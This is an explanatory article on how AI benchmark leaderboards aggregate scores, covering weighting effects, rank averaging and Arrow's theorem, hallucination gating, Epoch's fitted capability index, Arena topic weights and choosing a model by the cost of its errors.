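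Counting accuracy and hallucination rate separately can slightly lower a model's index score when it learns more answers and makes no new mistakes. Suppose a model gets 790 of 1,000 questions right and 120 wrong, and abstains on the other 90, which is close to Claude Fable 5.2's results. Its hallucination rate is 120/210, or 57.1%, and AA-Omniscience adds 7.90 + 2.14 = 10.04 points to its index score. If the model then learns the answers to ten of the questions it abstained on, it has 800 right, 120 wrong and 80 abstentions. Its hallucination rate rises to 120/200, or 60%, and AA-Omniscience adds only 8.00 + 2.00 = 10.00 points.

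### One set of scores, two opposite orders

The next table gives three invented models' scores for instruction-following (the share of prompts on which they met every constraint), preference (their win rate against a fixed baseline) and factuality (the share of their answers that contained no false claims). Each of the last three columns combines these scores with different weights, listed in the same order.

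| Model | Instructions | Preference | Factuality | Equal weights | 40/40/20 | 25/25/50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 85 | 50 | 71.7 | 76.0 | 66.3 |
| B | 75 | 70 | 68 | 71.0 | 71.6 | 70.3 |
| C | 65 | 60 | 85 | 70.0 | 67.0 | 73.8 |

With equal weights, the models almost tie. The other two sets of weights both look reasonable, but they rank the models in opposite orders. The right set depends on what someone wants the model for, so the test results can't determine it.

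### Stated and effective weights

A test's effect on the ranking depends on how much its scores vary between models, as well as on its published weight. If all the models score about the same on a test, it adds nearly the same number of points to each of them and hardly changes their order. Multiplying a test's weight by the standard deviation of its scores gives a rough measure of its influence.

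Here are five more invented models, which a leaderboard ranks by giving each of three tests a weight of one third:

| Model | Instructions | Preference | Factuality | Average score | Average standardized score | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 96 | 60 | 44 | 66.7 | **0.65** | 2.3 |
| E | 94 | 49 | 70 | **71.0** | 0.54 | 2.3 |
| F | 95 | 55 | 52 | 67.3 | 0.45 | **2.0** |
| G | 92 | 47 | 50 | 63.0 | −0.63 | 4.0 |
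| H | 90 | 48 | 46 | 61.3 | −1.01 | 4.3 |

The standard deviations are 2.2 points for instructions, 5.0 for preference and 9.2 for factuality. A model one standard deviation above average on factuality gains 3.1 points in the average, compared with 0.7 points for instructions. Although the stated weights are equal, the factuality test has more than four times as much influence as the instruction test. Model E ranks first because of its very good factuality score.

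The same thing happens in the real index. At the launch of version 5, Claude Opus 5.5 was 12 points ahead of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weights model, whose developer had announced the weights but not yet released them. Opus 5.5 led by 25 points on Terminal-Bench-Science and 31 on HLE-Diamond. Those two leads account for about 6.9 points of the gap, or 57%, although the two tests make up only a quarter of the index. In version 4.3, the leader was only three points ahead of the best open model, so much of the wider gap probably comes from the new tests.

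A leaderboard can correct for this by standardizing, which means subtracting each test's average from its scores and dividing by the test's standard deviation. Every test then has the same spread, and model D wins. But standardizing magnifies noise. The one-point gap between D and F on instructions could easily be chance, and it now counts as much as a gap of more than four points on factuality.

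Another option is to average the models' ranks, which puts model F first overall even though it doesn't come first on any test. *Vote'n'Rank* (2022) argues that averaging scores treats all metrics as the same kind of quantity, and proposes voting rules instead. Using ranks avoids that problem but ignores how far apart the models' scores are.

Another weakness of average ranks is that the order of two models can depend on which other models are included. If the leaderboard drops G and H, which are worse than F on every test, the average ranks become 1.7 for D, 2.0 for F and 2.3 for E. D now ranks above F, although neither model's scores have changed.

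### What social choice theory implies

Social choice theory studies how to combine many people's preferences into one collective decision. When the theory is applied to a leaderboard, the tests take the place of the voters.

To keep weak models from affecting the order at the top, a leaderboard can compare models two at a time and favor the one that wins on most tests. D beats both E and F on two tests out of three, whether or not G and H are included. But majorities can contradict each other, as in the South Pole example at the start. The constraint checker and the voter rank the Shackleton answer above the curt one, the constraint checker and the fact checker rank the curt answer above the long one, and the voter and the fact checker rank the long answer above the Shackleton one. Each answer beats one rival and loses to the other, so there is no winner. The Marquis de Condorcet described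 such cycles in 1785.

In 1950, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule based only on rankings can avoid every problem of this kind. If there are at least three models and two tests, no rule can meet all of these conditions:

- It produces a consistent ranking for every possible combination of test results.
- If every test ranks one model above another, so does the overall ranking.
- The order of two models depends only on how the tests order those two.
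- No single test always decides the result.

Averaging ranks violates the third condition, and majority voting violates the first. The theorem doesn't apply to a weighted average of raw scores, because that method uses the size of the gaps between scores as well as their order. However, somebody has to decide how many points on one test are worth a point on another. A pairwise rating can also change when other models join, so Artificial Analysis freezes each model's AA-Briefcase rating when the model enters the Intelligence Index.

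Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, looked for these problems in HELM MMLU, which has results for 23 older models on 57 academic subjects. They used measures of accuracy, speed and answer length as the voters. They found at least one majority cycle in 51 subjects. When they averaged ranks, adding a model reversed the order of two others in 44 subjects. In one case, they added a version of Llama 2 that was less accurate than all 15 models already in the table, and Claude 3 Opus fell from third place to fifth, behind GPT-3.5.

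These counts come from a search for such cases, so they show that the problems are easy to find, not that most comparisons have them. Across a much larger set of comparisons, majority voting gave a consistent ranking 94% of the time, compared with 67% for random rankings. The ranking was always consistent when the three measures were versions of accuracy, but only 81% of the time when they were accuracy, speed and length. A consistent overall ranking is therefore easiest to get when the tests mostly agree, but that is also when it adds the least to what any single test already shows.

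Gordienko and colleagues also describe conditions that rule out cycles. One, called single-peakedness, requires that the models can be arranged on a line, such as from small to large, so that each test ranks models lower the farther they are in either direction from its top-ranked model. With three models, this means that at least one must never come last. The South Pole example fails this condition because each answer comes last once. A leaderboard designer can run checks like this before publishing a ranking. If the majorities form a cycle, Gordienko and colleagues recommend publishing a shortlist of the models involved.

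### Gating

A leaderboard can use a gate, a condition that an answer has to meet to receive any credit, so that good work can't make up for false claims. Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* tests models on 120 legal tasks, each with a rubric of 44 to 90 items. A task's score is the share of three LLM judges that pass the work on every item. The score is zero if the work contains a material hallucination, meaning one that would mislead a reader on a point of substance.

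| Model | Rubric items passed | Material hallucinations per task | Final score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra for Law 6.2 (max) | 94.4% | 0.03 | 20.8% | 1 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (max) | 93.8% | 0.06 | 15.0% | 2 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 (max) | 96.0% | 1.68 | 8.9% | 10 |
| GPT-6 Astra (max) | 90.6% | 0.03 | 8.6% | 11 |

Muse Spark 1.3 passed more rubric items than any other model in the top 15 but finished tenth. Artificial Analysis added the gate after studies by Harvey, a legal AI company, found that when legal experts compared two thorough documents, hallucinations strongly affected which one they preferred. Experts who read closely may therefore penalize errors that Arena's visitors overlook.

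The final score doesn't show why a model failed. Muse Spark 1.3 and GPT-6 Astra have almost the same score, but one makes things up and the other misses more of the requirements. A law firm that checks every citation might reasonably prefer the one that makes things up, because the firm would catch the false citations.

A gate also makes scores depend heavily on how false claims are identified, which here is done by a process that uses GPT-6 Sol, an OpenAI model. The eight OpenAI entries in the top 15 have between 0.03 and 0.09 material hallucinations per task, while the seven from other developers have between 0.36 and 1.68. OpenAI's models may hallucinate that much less, but the checker may also be less likely to flag false claims from models that resemble it. Artificial Analysis found minimal self-preference in the rubric judges, but that finding doesn't cover this checker. Repeating the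 check with another company's model would help to settle this.

### A single fitted scale

The Epoch Capabilities Index has no fixed weights. Epoch AI assumes that each model has one capability, C, and that each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a slope, α. The expected score is

1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

Software estimates all these values together, using results from 41 benchmarks. The models don't need scores on the same benchmarks, so the index can compare models from different years. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

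A benchmark's slope largely determines how well it separates models. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, have the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes:

| Model's capability | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

When a model's capability is far above a benchmark's difficulty, it scores close to 100% whatever its exact capability. A saturated benchmark therefore loses its influence on the combined score without anyone having to remove it.

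The formula cannot represent a strength or weakness that shows up on only one test. If a model with a capability of 150 scores 40% on WeirdML instead of the expected 59%, the software lowers its capability estimate slightly and treats the rest of the difference as noise. Epoch AI warns in its FAQ that highly specialized models may get low scores even if they are very capable in their field.

This is a particular problem for factuality. If strong models do no better than weak ones on a test, the formula fits a nearly flat slope to its results, and the test has almost no influence. Hallucination rates may behave like this, since some of the strongest models guess often and others rarely do. Adding a hallucination test to the index might therefore barely change the ranking, however much users care about hallucination.

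### Weights set by the crowd or by the user

Arena's overall rating also weights topics, although nobody chose the weights. Each vote counts about equally, so a topic's weight is roughly its share of the votes. Suppose a model wins 60% of its battles on programming prompts and 48% on everything else. If programming makes up 30% of the votes, the model wins 51.6% overall. If programming makes up 10%, it wins 49.2% and drops below average.

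Jung and colleagues compared the model rankings for individual topics with the overall ranking. The rank correlation was above 0.93 for home maintenance but only 0.76 for simple questions and quick facts, 0.70 for web design and 0.60 for data processing. The overall ranking is therefore a weaker guide for someone who mostly wants quick facts than for someone who wants help with home maintenance.

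A few votes can also determine which model ranks first when the scores are close. Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, analyzed about 57,000 Arena votes and found that reversing three of them changed the top model. They picked the three most influential votes, and changing votes at random hardly affected the ranking, so the result mainly shows how small the lead was.

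Jung and colleagues built a tool that sorts Arena prompts into 53 topics and lets users set their own weights. The user selects topics, reads sample prompts and weights each topic, and the ranking updates. In one of the paper's scenarios, a team building a tutoring app for teenagers removes software development and gives more weight to explanations suited to the audience. Ten people with experience in AI tried the tool in 45-minute interviews. The results suggest that it helped them look beyond the overall ranking, but the study didn't test whether they chose better models.

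Personal weights have two limits. First, narrow topics have few votes, so their scores are less precise. MiniMax-M1 has 138 wins and 30 losses in mathematics, which gives its win rate a margin of error of about six percentage points. Second, even a weight of 100% on quick facts ranks models by which answers people liked, not by accuracy.

### One number or a profile

The best argument for combining scores into a single number is that benchmarks mostly agree, which is Epoch AI's reason for building an index. Averaging also reduces noise. If nine equally weighted tests each have an independent error of three points, their average has an error of one point.

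A single number also makes it harder for developers to advertise only their best results. When version 5 of the Intelligence Index came out, six models from five developers each led at least one of its nine tests, so each of those developers could have claimed to have the best model. A total also helps readers draw up a shortlist quickly. For example, GPT-6.1 Sol came within four points of Claude Opus 5.5 at about an eighth of the cost per task.

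Even as a rough guide, a total can be misleading if the reader doesn't know which version and settings produced it. According to VentureBeat, the top score fell from 73 to about 50 when version 4.0 replaced version 3, because the tests had become harder. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 58 at maximum effort and 35 at low effort.

Averages also hide uneven performance. Raschka's online gallery of model designs (2026) lists each model's total on the Intelligence Index next to its scores in the four categories. Mistral Large 4 scores 26.0 overall, with 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for general knowledge. A model that scored 26 in every category would have the same total but score much lower in knowledge work.

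Even this profile is too coarse to show whether a model makes things up. The general category is 40% AA-Omniscience accuracy, 40% HLE-Diamond and only 20% non-hallucination, so a model that habitually guesses can still score well in it. A buyer worried about fabrication needs separate scores for instruction-following, human preference and factuality.

To use such a profile, a buyer has to work out what each kind of failure would cost. Suppose a museum wants one of the three models A, B and C to write 200 exhibit labels, each with a strict word limit. A curator will check every label. Correcting a false claim takes 20 minutes of research, and trimming a label that is too long takes two. If the models do as well on labels as on the tests, the expected work is:

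| Model | Labels with false claims | Labels that break the limit | Curator's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 40 | 35 hours |
| B | 64 | 50 | 23 hours |
| C | 30 | 70 | 12 hours |

Model C is the best choice, although it has the lowest scores for both instruction-following and preference. These costs serve as weights. The museum can estimate them, but it would have no good way to decide whether factuality deserves a weight of 20% or 50%.

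The same museum might choose A for its newsletter, because the staff supply the few facts and readers have to enjoy the text. If the newsletter summarized the museum's own catalog, the relevant factuality score would be one that measures grounding rather than recall.

However, if a chatbot answers visitors' questions with nobody checking, an appealing style doesn't make up for factual errors, such as telling a school group that Shackleton reached the Pole. The museum should therefore set a minimum factuality score before it compares anything else, because a weighted average would rank one model first even if none were accurate enough. Only model C meets a minimum of 80. If the museum requires 90, no model qualifies, and it should keep answering the questions itself.
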